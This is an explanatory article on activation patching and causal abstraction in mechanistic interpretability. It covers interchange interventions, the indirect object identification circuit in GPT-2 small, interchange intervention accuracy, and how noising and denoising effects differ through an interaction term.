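# Choosing which components to hold fixed or swap when testing explanations of neural networks

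## Swapping activations between two runs of a network

In activation patching, a researcher runs a neural network on one input and stores an internal value, then runs the network on a second input and overwrites the corresponding value with the stored one. If the output changes, the overwritten value had some causal role in producing it. The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among the method's other names.

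An explanation of a network usually assigns jobs to its parts, such as finding the repeated word or copying the answer. Researchers test the explanation by swapping one part's activations and checking whether the effects match that part's supposed job. The result depends on settings that often go unstated, and understanding those settings requires knowing how the network's parts are connected.

### A transformer as a graph of components

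Most of this research studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

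Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of this process that most later work uses. At each token position runs a residual stream, a running sum of vectors. Every head and every MLP reads from the stream and adds its own output back in. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

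where $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the summed output of the layer's heads and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the heads have written to it. (The formula omits layer normalization, a rescaling that each layer applies to what it reads.) Working through the layers one by one, the final stream comes out as the embedding plus everything that every head and MLP has written.

We can treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components, meaning parts whose output a researcher can read and replace: an attention head, an MLP, or the residual stream at one layer and position. An edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. A component is upstream of any component its output can reach, and those components are downstream of it. A circuit is a subset of this graph that someone proposes as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values,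 and some experiments need to distinguish them. The head compares the query at its own position with the keys at that position and earlier ones to set how much attention each position gets. It then copies a mix of the values from those positions, weighted by attention, to its own position.

Components add to the stream and never replace it, so information can always go around any one of them. The embedding, for example, has a direct path to the output that skips every layer. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the routes around a component its bypass. These routes are the skip connection, which carries the old stream forward, and the other heads in the same layer. *Beyond Importance* (2026) notes that replacing the vector one component writes changes only that component's contribution to the stream.

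A large enough swap removes the bypass. In *Whose Effect Is It*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, for two inputs of equal length, copying the whole stream at every position of one layer from the second input's run into the first's gives exactly the second input's output, because the later layers depend only on what was copied. Copying a single position does not have this effect. In one of their examples, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Copying the early-layer state at either word moves Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the output still depends on the other word from the original review.

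### One interchange intervention, step by step

The researcher makes the edited run on the base input and takes the replacement value from the source input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ in little besides the landmark. If the Colosseum prompt is the base, the Louvre prompt is the source.

1. Run the source prompt and store the output of one component, say the MLP in a middle layer at the landmark's last token.
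2. Run the base prompt without edits and record the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the base prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen MLP, discard its output and write the stored vector in its place.
4. Compute everything after that point from the altered stream.
5. Compare the logits with those of the unedited run.

*PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as two prompts and three forward passes. A shift in the output toward "Paris" means that the stored vector carried information about the landmark that the rest of the network could use. Researchers usually repeat the experiment across layers, positions and many prompt pairs.

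By default, components upstream of the swap keep their base values because they ran before the edit. The other heads in the same layer also keep theirs, since heads in a layer do not read one another's outputs. Everything downstream can change, and may pass the change on, amplify it or counteract it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) swaps heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Of the other heads under study, the swap can affect ten in layers 10 and 11, but not the ten in layer 8 and earlier or the two in layer 9.

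The stored value also depends on earlier components in the source run, which is easier to overlook. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the base input is random words and the source input is "Nobel Peace", swapping only the neuron makes the network predict "Prize", although the head is still processing random words. The neuron's stored value already reflects the head's output in the source run, so swapping the neuron also brings in the head's effect without swapping the head.

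### Three choices behind every swap

Any experiment of this type therefore fixes three things, whether or not the researcher states them:

- which component receives a new value;
- which upstream components had changed when the network computed that new value;
- which other components the researcher freezes and which the network recomputes.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses "freezing" to mean holding a component at its value from the unedited base run, even when something upstream of it has changed.

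A toy network shows how much these choices matter. Components $a$ and $b$ in the first layer each copy the input number $x$. Component $c$ in the second layer computes $a \times b$. The output is $a + c$, so $a$ affects the output both directly and through $c$. The base input, 2, gives 2 + 4 = 6, and the source input, 5, gives 5 + 25 = 30.

| Experiment on the base input | $a$ | $c$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
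| Swap $c$, using its value from the full source run | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Swap $c$, using the value it takes when only $a$ has changed | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Swap $a$ and recompute $c$ | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Swap $a$ and freeze $c$ | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Swap $a$ and $b$ together and recompute $c$ | 5 | 25 | 30 |

Swapping $c$ gives 27 and 12 in two of the rows, and swapping $a$ alone gives 15 and 9 in two others. None of these numbers is the true importance of the component swapped. When $a$ is swapped, freezing $c$ isolates the direct route from $a$ to the output, while recomputing $c$ measures both that route and the one through $c$, with $b$ still at its base value. Only the last row reproduces the source output, because swapping $a$ and $b$ together leaves no route around the swapped components.

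### Indirect object identification

Many papers test their methods on a small task called indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in 2022. A typical clean prompt, one that shows the behaviour, is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, "John", appears twice, so a model can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the repeated one and outputting the other.

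A corrupted prompt removes or changes the behaviour while keeping the sentence structure. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the rule does not apply. They chose names of one token each to keep the positions in the two prompts aligned. Putting corrupted values into a clean run is called noising, and putting clean values into a corrupted run is called denoising. The two can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

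The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda favour this measure because it ignores components that raise both names' logits equally, detects partial effects, and is nearly linear in the residual stream, so contributions roughly add up. But on a corrupted prompt that makes the wrong name likely, a swap that merely damages the network lowers the wrong name's logit, which can be mistaken for progress toward the right one.

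Wang and colleagues explained the behaviour with 26 attention heads in seven groups. The label 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
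| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as name movers do, but push the copied name's logit down |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more to the output once the name movers are disabled |

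Later measurements have complicated some of these labels. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the backup heads (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. The list also describes only one trained network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. All six solve the task at least 98.9% of the time, but transferring the answer by swapping activations takes three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applies the same task to GPT-2 and to the newer models LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

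### Why a changed output does not confirm an explanation

Many rival explanations predict that a swap will change the output, so the change alone favours none of them. In an example from a Stanford AI Lab post, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds the first two and holds the result in a hidden state. The base input is [1, 3, 5], with output 9, and the source input is [4, 5, 6]. Copying the hidden state from the source run into the base run should replace 1 + 3 = 4 with 4 + 5 = 9 and produce 9 + 5 = 14. If the state held only the first number, the output would be 12, and if it held the complete sum, the output would be 15. All three results differ from 9, but only 14 fits the hypothesis. The post treats a single 14 as one piece of evidence and requires agreement on all inputs, a requirement that the theory of causal abstraction makes precise.

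Even if every swap gives the predicted result, the hidden state could hold the first two numbers separately rather than their sum. Swapping such a state would also give 14 here and the correct result on every other pair. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes the general point that replacing an entire state shows where something important travels, but not which feature of the state matters.

Varying the source prompt can show what information a component passes on. Wang and colleagues swapped the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads into clean runs from several kinds of source. When the source kept all the positions but used random names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to"), the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When the source kept "John" as the repeated name but reversed the order of the first two names, it fell to −0.99, and the network now preferred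 "John". So the heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and position matters more, whereas a single source prompt would have shown only that the heads matter.

The prompt pair also limits what a swap can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts reveals components that respond to the person, but misses those that register that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a swap may move several correlated variables together, and that it may put the network into a state that no real input produces.

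Redundancy can also make patching and ablation give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealized model, that when several components each carry enough of the signal, patching in one can be sufficient to flip a decision even though removing any single one leaves the decision unchanged. GPT-2 small comes close to this on the IOI task. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages over corrupted prompts, the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

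## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A swap tests an explanation only if the explanation predicts the swap's result. To get a prediction for every possible swap, researchers write the explanation as a small program with named variables, which they can edit just as they edit the network. They copy a value into one part of the network, copy the corresponding value into the matching variable of the program, and compare the two results. The theory behind this comparison is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025) sets it out for neural networks.

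### Causal models, alignments and the abstraction condition

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces some of the mechanisms with constants. For a model $M$ and an intervention $i$, $M_i$ is the edited model and $\mathrm{Solve}(M_i)$ is the setting of all variables that satisfies its equations. If the model has no loops, there is exactly one such setting. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations and whose mechanisms are the computations of its layers. It serves as the low-level model $L$. The explanation is a much smaller causal model, the high-level model $H$.

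An alignment connects the two models, and it has two parts:

- a partition, which gives each high-level variable $X$ its own set of low-level variables, without overlaps, and puts the rest in a set that the explanation ignores;
- a translation map $\pi_X$ for each high-level variable, which turns settings of its low-level set into values of $X$.

Together the maps translate a whole state of the network into a state of $H$. This combined map is $\tau$. They also translate interventions, by a map $\omega$: fixing the low-level set of $X$ to some setting corresponds to fixing $X$ to the translated value. $H$ is a causal abstraction of $L$ under the alignment if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

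$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the resulting state. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and then runs the high-level model. The two results must agree on every high-level variable, including those between input and output.

Researchers rarely know the translation maps in advance, so Geiger and colleagues derive them from ordinary runs. If an input puts the aligned site in state $z$ and gives $X$ the value $v$, then $z$ translates to $v$. A researcher therefore only has to specify where the network stores a variable, not how the network encodes it. If two inputs put the site in the same state but give $X$ different values, there is no consistent translation and the abstraction fails. The method also gives no translation for states that no input produces, so researchers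 can use it to interpret only those internal interventions that copy states from real runs.

### One source input or several

Those are the interchange interventions. With one source input $s$ and a set of target variables $X$, the intervention is

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(M, s, X) = \mathrm{Proj}_X(\mathrm{Solve}(M_s)).$$

Here $M_s$ is the model run on the source, and $\mathrm{Proj}_X$ keeps the values of $X$ and drops the rest. The researcher fixes $X$ to these values and runs $M$ on the base input. With several sources $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and non-overlapping target sets $X_1, \dots, X_k$, the formula becomes

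$$\mathrm{IntInv}(M, \langle s_1, \dots, s_k\rangle, \langle X_1, \dots, X_k\rangle) = \bigcup_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{Proj}_{X_j}(\mathrm{Solve}(M_{s_j})).$$

Each source gets its own unedited run and supplies the values for its own targets. (Recursive interchange interventions take values from runs that already contain swaps, which helps to isolate single paths.)

Under the formula, the replacement value comes from a full source run, and everything downstream is recomputed except any other targets. The alignment determines which component to swap.

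Swapping several variables at once can expose errors that single swaps miss. Suppose a network stores the same bit in five places and outputs the majority. Under a rival explanation, it outputs 1 only if at least four copies are 1. After any single swap, the copies are unanimous or split four to one, and both rules give the same answer. But if the base bit is 1 and the researcher sets two copies to 0, three copies remain at 1, so the network outputs 1 while the rival explanation predicts 0.

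### The hierarchical equality task

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task on four shapes. The answer is True if the first two shapes and the last two shapes both form matching pairs, or if neither pair matches, and False otherwise. The obvious high-level model has two intermediate variables, $Y_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $Y_2$ for whether the second pair matches. Its output $Z$ is True when $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are equal.

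| Run | Shapes | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | triangle, triangle, triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | triangle, square, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base with $Y_1$ from the source | triangle, triangle, triangle, square | False | False | True |

The base and source runs both output False when unedited, but under the high-level model, swapping $Y_1$ should produce True. A site that held only the source's final answer could only carry False into the base run. Swapping an intermediate variable is therefore a stronger test than copying an answer, because the predicted output appears only if the network combines a value from the source with a value from the base.

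After one swap, several explanations still fit the result. The next table adds a second source, (square, square, triangle, triangle), with the same base, and lists the output expected under each of several hypotheses about what the site holds.

| What the site holds | Output with the first source | Output with the second source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | False | False |
| The final answer $Z$ | False | True |
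| The first shape | False | True |
| The second shape | True | True |
| Whether the first pair matches ($Y_1$) | True | False |

Only $Y_1$ gives True and then False. As in the earlier three-number example, a site that held both parts separately would also pass every swap. This counts as a match under causal abstraction, because a translation map may send many network states to one high-level value.

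The network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for this task works this way. It represents each shape by two numbers. Four neurons in its first hidden layer hold the differences between the first shape's numbers and the second's, and four more do the same for the second pair. If the first two shapes match, the first four neurons are all zero, which translates to True. The six ordered pairs of unlike shapes produce six different settings of these neurons, all of which translate to False.

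Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 pairings of a base with a source for swapping $Y_1$ or $Y_2$ alone, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources for swapping both. The abstraction condition holds for all of them. If a network is trained on the same task, we can't tell from its weights whether it uses this algorithm. Finding the variables requires distributed alignment search, a method that learns a rotated coordinate system for the activations.

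### The inputs upstream of the swap

In the high-level model, the first two shapes affect the answer only through $Y_1$, so they make no difference once $Y_1$ is fixed. A swap in a transformer does not guarantee this, because information about the base input's first two shapes may still reach later layers by a path that bypasses the swapped site. If a later head compares those shapes again, the network may still output False after the swap. To pass the test on all pairs of base and source inputs, the site must carry everything about the first two shapes that the output depends on.

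The output must also not depend on any information the site carries about the second pair. The site's replacement value may reflect the source's third and fourth shapes as well as its first two. If later layers used that information, the swap would bring in part of the source's second pair, and some outputs would differ from the prediction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about a network that adds three numbers. The site aligned with the sum of the first two may depend on the third number and even correlate with it. If every swap succeeds, the network does not use the information about the third number at that site.

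A swap may therefore fail because the site lacks the variable, or because the site holds it but a second copy reaches the output by another route.

A high-level model can also represent a bypass as a separate arrow. Suppose two high-level models of the earlier toy network, whose output is $a + c$, both align a variable $S = x^2$ with $c$. One computes the output as $\sqrt{S} + S$ and the other as $x + S$, so they agree on every positive input. With base 2 and source 5, swapping $S$ gives 30 in the first model and 27 in the second. Swapping $c$ in the network gives 27, because $a$ still carries the base value. This result rules out the first model, in which $S$ screens off the input from the output, and supports the second, which has a direct arrow from the input to the output.

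### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks seldom satisfy the abstraction condition exactly, so researchers usually report how often it holds for the output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{out}}(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i))) = \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{out}}(\mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}))\big]\Big].$$

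$P$ is a probability distribution over interventions, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

The score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the equality task, if every shape is equally likely, a pair matches with probability 1/3. A random base and a random source then have the same value of $Y_1$ with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, and in those cases the high-level model predicts no change. If the network solves the task, a site with no influence on the output would therefore score 56% for $Y_1$. A site that held only the final answer would also score 56%, because the source's answer agrees with the prediction whenever the base and source have the same $Y_2$.

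Scores can also differ widely between variables of the same explanation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports IIA for the IOI algorithm of Wang and colleagues in GPT-2, with 200 prompt pairs for each of three seeds. In the unmodified model, swapping the output variable, aligned with the name mover heads, gave 0.995, while swapping an intermediate variable, aligned with the S-inhibition heads that feed them, gave 0.645. After extra training meant to concentrate the behaviour in a small circuit, the scores were 0.995 and 0.930. A comparison circuit with matched accuracy scored 0.985 and 0.735. The output scores are nearly the same in all three cases because that swap mostly tests whether the name movers can deliver a name. The low intermediate score in the unmodified model does not show which part of the explanation is wrong. The S-inhibition heads may carry something other than the proposed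 variable, or the same signal may bypass them through other components.

### Approximate abstraction

IIA is one instance of a more general measure. To grade how closely $H$ approximates $L$, Geiger and colleagues leave three things for the researcher to choose:

- a distance $\mathrm{Sim}$ between two states of the high-level model;
- a distribution $P$ over interventions;
- a statistic $\mathbb{S}$ that turns the resulting distances into one number.

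The degree of approximation is then

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\big[\mathrm{Sim}(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)), \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}))\big].$$

They illustrate the formula with a model that adds two whole numbers and a coarser model that adds only multiples of ten. One way to translate between them is to round every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25 = 42, the sum rounds down to 40, but the coarse model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The two totals differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. If the distance is the difference between the totals, the statistic is the mean, and all pairs of last digits are equally likely, the formula gives 4.5.

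Changing any of the three choices changes the grade of the same pair of models. If the statistic is the maximum, as in an earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues, the error is 10. If the researcher counts exact agreement instead of measuring the difference, the coarse model is right 55% of the time. If the distribution covers only numbers whose last digits add up to less than ten, the error is zero. IIA uses the mean as its statistic and compares only whether the final outputs agree. It doesn't specify the distribution, so two IIA scores are comparable only if the researchers drew their pairs in the same way.

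### The 2021 experiment on BERT

Geiger, Lu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on BERT, a 12-layer transformer from 2018. The task was natural language inference, which means classifying whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Their artificial dataset combined quantifiers, negation and modifiers in many ways. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". After training on the dataset, BERT labelled 88.5% of the hardest test examples correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older, recurrent type of network.

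A known algorithm solves the task by working out the logical relation between matching phrases of the two sentences, such as their object noun phrases, and combining these relations step by step into the final label. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested 13 of its steps separately. For each step, they wrote a high-level model whose only intermediate variable was the relation computed at that step, and they tried dozens of locations in BERT for that variable.

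They sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and, at each location, ran swaps for all one million ordered pairs. A swap succeeded if the network's output after it matched the high-level model's. They then drew a graph of the examples, connecting two if the swap succeeded in both directions. In a clique, a set of examples that are all connected to one another, every swap succeeds, so the high-level model is an abstraction of the network on those examples. They reported the largest clique that contained at least one "impactful" pair, for which the high-level model predicts a changed output.

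The best result was for the relation between the object noun phrases, where the largest clique covered 38.3% of the examples in BERT and 0.7% in the LSTM. The location was the fourth-layer state above the adjective of the first sentence's object. For the other 12 steps, BERT's cliques covered between 5.5% and 21.4% of the examples, while none of the LSTM's covered more than 2.5%.

The contrast between the networks is large, but the 38.3% describes only the examples on which the hypothesis worked, at the best of many locations, and the researchers identified those examples after running the swaps. A clique needed only one impactful pair to qualify. The result is also weak evidence about exactly which words the variable depends on. The preferred model computed it from four words, and a rival that also included the first sentence's subject noun reached 37.2%. BERT's training had also included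 predicting the relation between every pair of matching phrases, which directly favored computing these relations.

The same experiment compared swaps with probes, which are classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations. Probes recovered the noun phrase relation at nearly every location tested, but swaps showed that BERT used it at only a few. Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain the difference with a small addition network that has three hidden units. One holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the third number, and the last holds the total of all three, but the output depends only on the last unit. A probe can recover the partial sum perfectly from the first unit, even though swapping that unit does not change the output.

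Later work has returned to the graph of successful swaps. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) argues that IIA summarizes the whole input space in one number and so doesn't show where an explanation fails. It searches for subsets of inputs on which the swaps succeed for every variable of the high-level model. An explanation with an IIA of 80% might hold perfectly for one type of input and fail for another, or it might fail occasionally on every type, and these two cases need different fixes.

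### Why perfect IIA does not establish abstraction

Even an IIA of 100% over all possible swaps can go with a wrong explanation, because IIA compares only outputs. Take a network whose input is one bit $x$. Units $A$ and $B$ each copy $x$ directly from the input, and the output is always 0. The proposed high-level model also outputs 0, but in it $A$ copies $x$ and $B$ copies $A$. On ordinary inputs, all the values match. Now take 0 as the base and 1 as the source, and swap $A$:

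| Model | $A$ | $B$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High-level model | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs must agree after any swap, so IIA is 100%, but the explanation contains a link from $A$ to $B$ that does not exist in the network. The explanation fails the full abstraction condition, which also compares $B$. IIA would also be 100% if the researcher aligned $A$ with a unit that is always zero and so holds no information about the input.

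A constant output is the extreme case, but the problem arises whenever part of a high-level model does not affect the output under the swaps researchers run. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the high-level model's output under the intervention and does not take into account its variables, mechanisms or causal graph. Two explanations that predict the same outputs therefore get the same score, even if their internal structures differ greatly. *PLOT* (2026) likewise treats a high IIA as support for the proposed correspondence on the tested pairs, not as proof of an exact abstraction.

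Comparing the intermediate variables would close this gap, but it takes more work. The network and the high-level model usually produce the same type of output, such as a label, so their outputs can be compared directly. To compare $B$ after swapping $A$, a researcher needs an explicit map from the network's activations to values of $B$, and the swap may produce activations that the map does not cover.

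### Interchange queries

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) formalizes interchange interventions and defines abstraction in terms of queries, which are questions a researcher can put to a model. An interchange query $\mathrm{Inc}(S_1, \dots, S_n)$ names $n$ non-overlapping sets of variables and takes $n + 1$ inputs, one base and one source for each set. It gives the values of the output variables when each set is set to the value it takes on its own source. The query leaves the inputs open, and filling them in produces a particular interchange intervention.

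$H$ is an interchange abstraction of $L$ if, for every such query, translating all $n + 1$ inputs and running the query on $H$ gives the same result as running the matching query on $L$ and translating the answer. Lorenz and Tull show that this is the usual abstraction condition restricted to internal states that source inputs produce, which makes it weaker. If a site is always 0 or 1 on real inputs, an interchange abstraction does not constrain what the network does when a researcher sets the site to 0.5. Their version of the usual condition does, because its translation maps cover every state. Geiger and colleagues allow maps that cover only some states, so in their theory the map can impose the same restriction.

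In this framework, the researcher also chooses which variables count as outputs, and these can include internal variables. The constant network passes if only the final answer counts, but fails after the swap of $A$ if $B$ counts as well. Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each mechanism of the high-level model must separately match a group of the network's mechanisms. The copying step from $A$ to $B$ would then need a counterpart in the network, regardless of the network's output.

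## Why a component's measured effect depends on the components around it

Researchers who already have a high-level model can check whether each swap gives the output that model predicts. Those still looking for a circuit usually start with the looser question of how much each component matters. They swap one component at a time, measure how much the output changes, and rank the components by the size of the change. They can do this by noising or denoising, and for some components the two methods give very different results.

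### Four runs of one network

A component has the value $m$ when the network runs on a clean prompt $x$, and $m'$ when it runs on a corrupted prompt $x'$. $Y(x, m')$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference, when the network runs on $x$ but the component is set to $m'$ and everything downstream of it is recomputed. Combining either prompt with either value gives four possible runs. The numbers come from the earlier toy network, where $a$ and $b$ copy the input and the output is $a + a \times b$. The component is $a$, its bypass is $b$, the clean input is 5 and the corrupted input is 2.

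| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | $Y(x, m)$ = 30 | $Y(x, m')$ = 12 |
| Corrupted prompt | $Y(x', m)$ = 15 | $Y(x', m')$ = 6 |

Noising compares the two runs in the top row, and denoising compares the two in the bottom row:

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(x, m) - Y(x, m') = 18,$$
$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(x', m) - Y(x', m') = 9.$$

The noising and denoising effects both compare the component's clean value with its corrupted value, and both are positive when the clean value raises the output. They differ only in the bypass, which carries clean values throughout the noising comparison and corrupted values throughout the denoising comparison.

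Subtracting the second line from the first gives the interaction effect:

$$\text{interaction} = Y(x, m) - Y(x', m) - Y(x, m') + Y(x', m') = 9.$$

The noising effect is therefore the denoising effect plus the interaction, for any network and any pair of prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive this identity for transformers and conclude that noising measures both what passes through the component and how much the component's contribution depends on the state of everything around it.

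The fourth comparison in the table gives the direct effect, which is the effect of changing the bypass while the component keeps its corrupted value. It is $Y(x, m') - Y(x', m') = 6$. The total effect of replacing the whole input is 24. Of this, 9 comes from changing the component alone, 6 comes from changing the bypass alone, and 9 appears only when both change together.

Researchers who replace a component with its average over many prompts, as Wang and colleagues did in their knockouts, cannot make this split. No single input produces the average, so they have no second run in which to insert the clean value.

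### Two quantities with one name

The term "natural indirect effect" can refer to either measure. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) introduced it with a medical example. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may affect recovery. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that runs through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken had they received the drug. The intermediate variable changes while the rest of the system stays at its reference value, which is denoising if the corrupted prompt is the reference.

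The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele splits the total effect differently. Studies that use his method, such as *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, add the interaction to Pearl's quantity and call the sum, which is the noising effect, the natural indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow this convention and call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by distinguishing a "pure" from a "total" natural indirect effect. Treating the clean prompt as the reference would also swap these labels, so "noising" and "denoising" are safer names.

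Pearl also showed why direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, although they do in linear models. In the toy network, the direct effect is 6 and the indirect effect is 9 by his definitions, which sum to 15, while the total effect is 24. In general, the total effect of going from $x'$ to $x$ equals the direct effect of that change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. The reverse indirect effect here is −18, so the total is 6 − (−18) = 24.

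### AND and OR

Suppose the component and its bypass each carry 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The network then combines the two values in one of three ways.

| Output | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component AND bypass | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Component OR bypass | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With AND, the clean run outputs 1, and corrupting the component alone changes the output to 0. Restoring the component in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0 because the bypass is still 0. With OR, corrupting the component alone leaves the output at 1 because the bypass is still 1, but restoring the component in the corrupted run changes the output back to 1.

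Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. However, noising tests necessity while the rest of the network is clean, and denoising tests sufficiency while the rest is corrupted. A component can pass one test and fail the other, so a sweep that uses only one test can miss every component of a certain kind.

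*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* cites a medical example of an AND relationship from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so Pearl's direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the treatment works.

In transformers, Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where one head depends on another, and OR structures where a backup head can take over. Backup is usually partial. They cite a study in which later components compensated for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed. In that case, noising the component would show only about 30% of its original contribution.

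### When the interaction is large

Vaidyanathan and colleagues relate the size of the interaction to the curvature of the downstream network. Let $\Psi$ be the output measure as a function of the residual stream that the component writes to. Switching from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes the component's contribution to the stream by $\delta_M$ and the rest of the stream at that point by $\delta_B$. If the stream's value in the corrupted run is $z'$, the four runs evaluate $\Psi$ at $z'$, $z' + \delta_M$, $z' + \delta_B$ and $z' + \delta_M + \delta_B$, which are the corners of a parallelogram.

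The denoising effect is the change in $\Psi$ along the side that starts at $z'$. The noising effect is the change along the opposite side, which starts at $z' + \delta_B$. If the two differ, the slope of $\Psi$ in the direction $\delta_M$ must have changed between the two sides, and a second derivative measures such a change. Integrating it over the parallelogram gives

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

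where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ (its Hessian), averaged over the parallelogram. In the toy network, the component and the bypass each change by 3 and the mixed second derivative is 1, so the formula gives 3 × 1 × 3 = 9, as before.

The interaction is zero if the component doesn't change between the prompts, if its bypass doesn't change, or if the output is the sum of one part that depends only on the component and another that depends only on the bypass. Otherwise it grows with the product of the two changes, so if the curvature is roughly constant, a corrupted prompt that changes both half as much produces about a quarter of the interaction.

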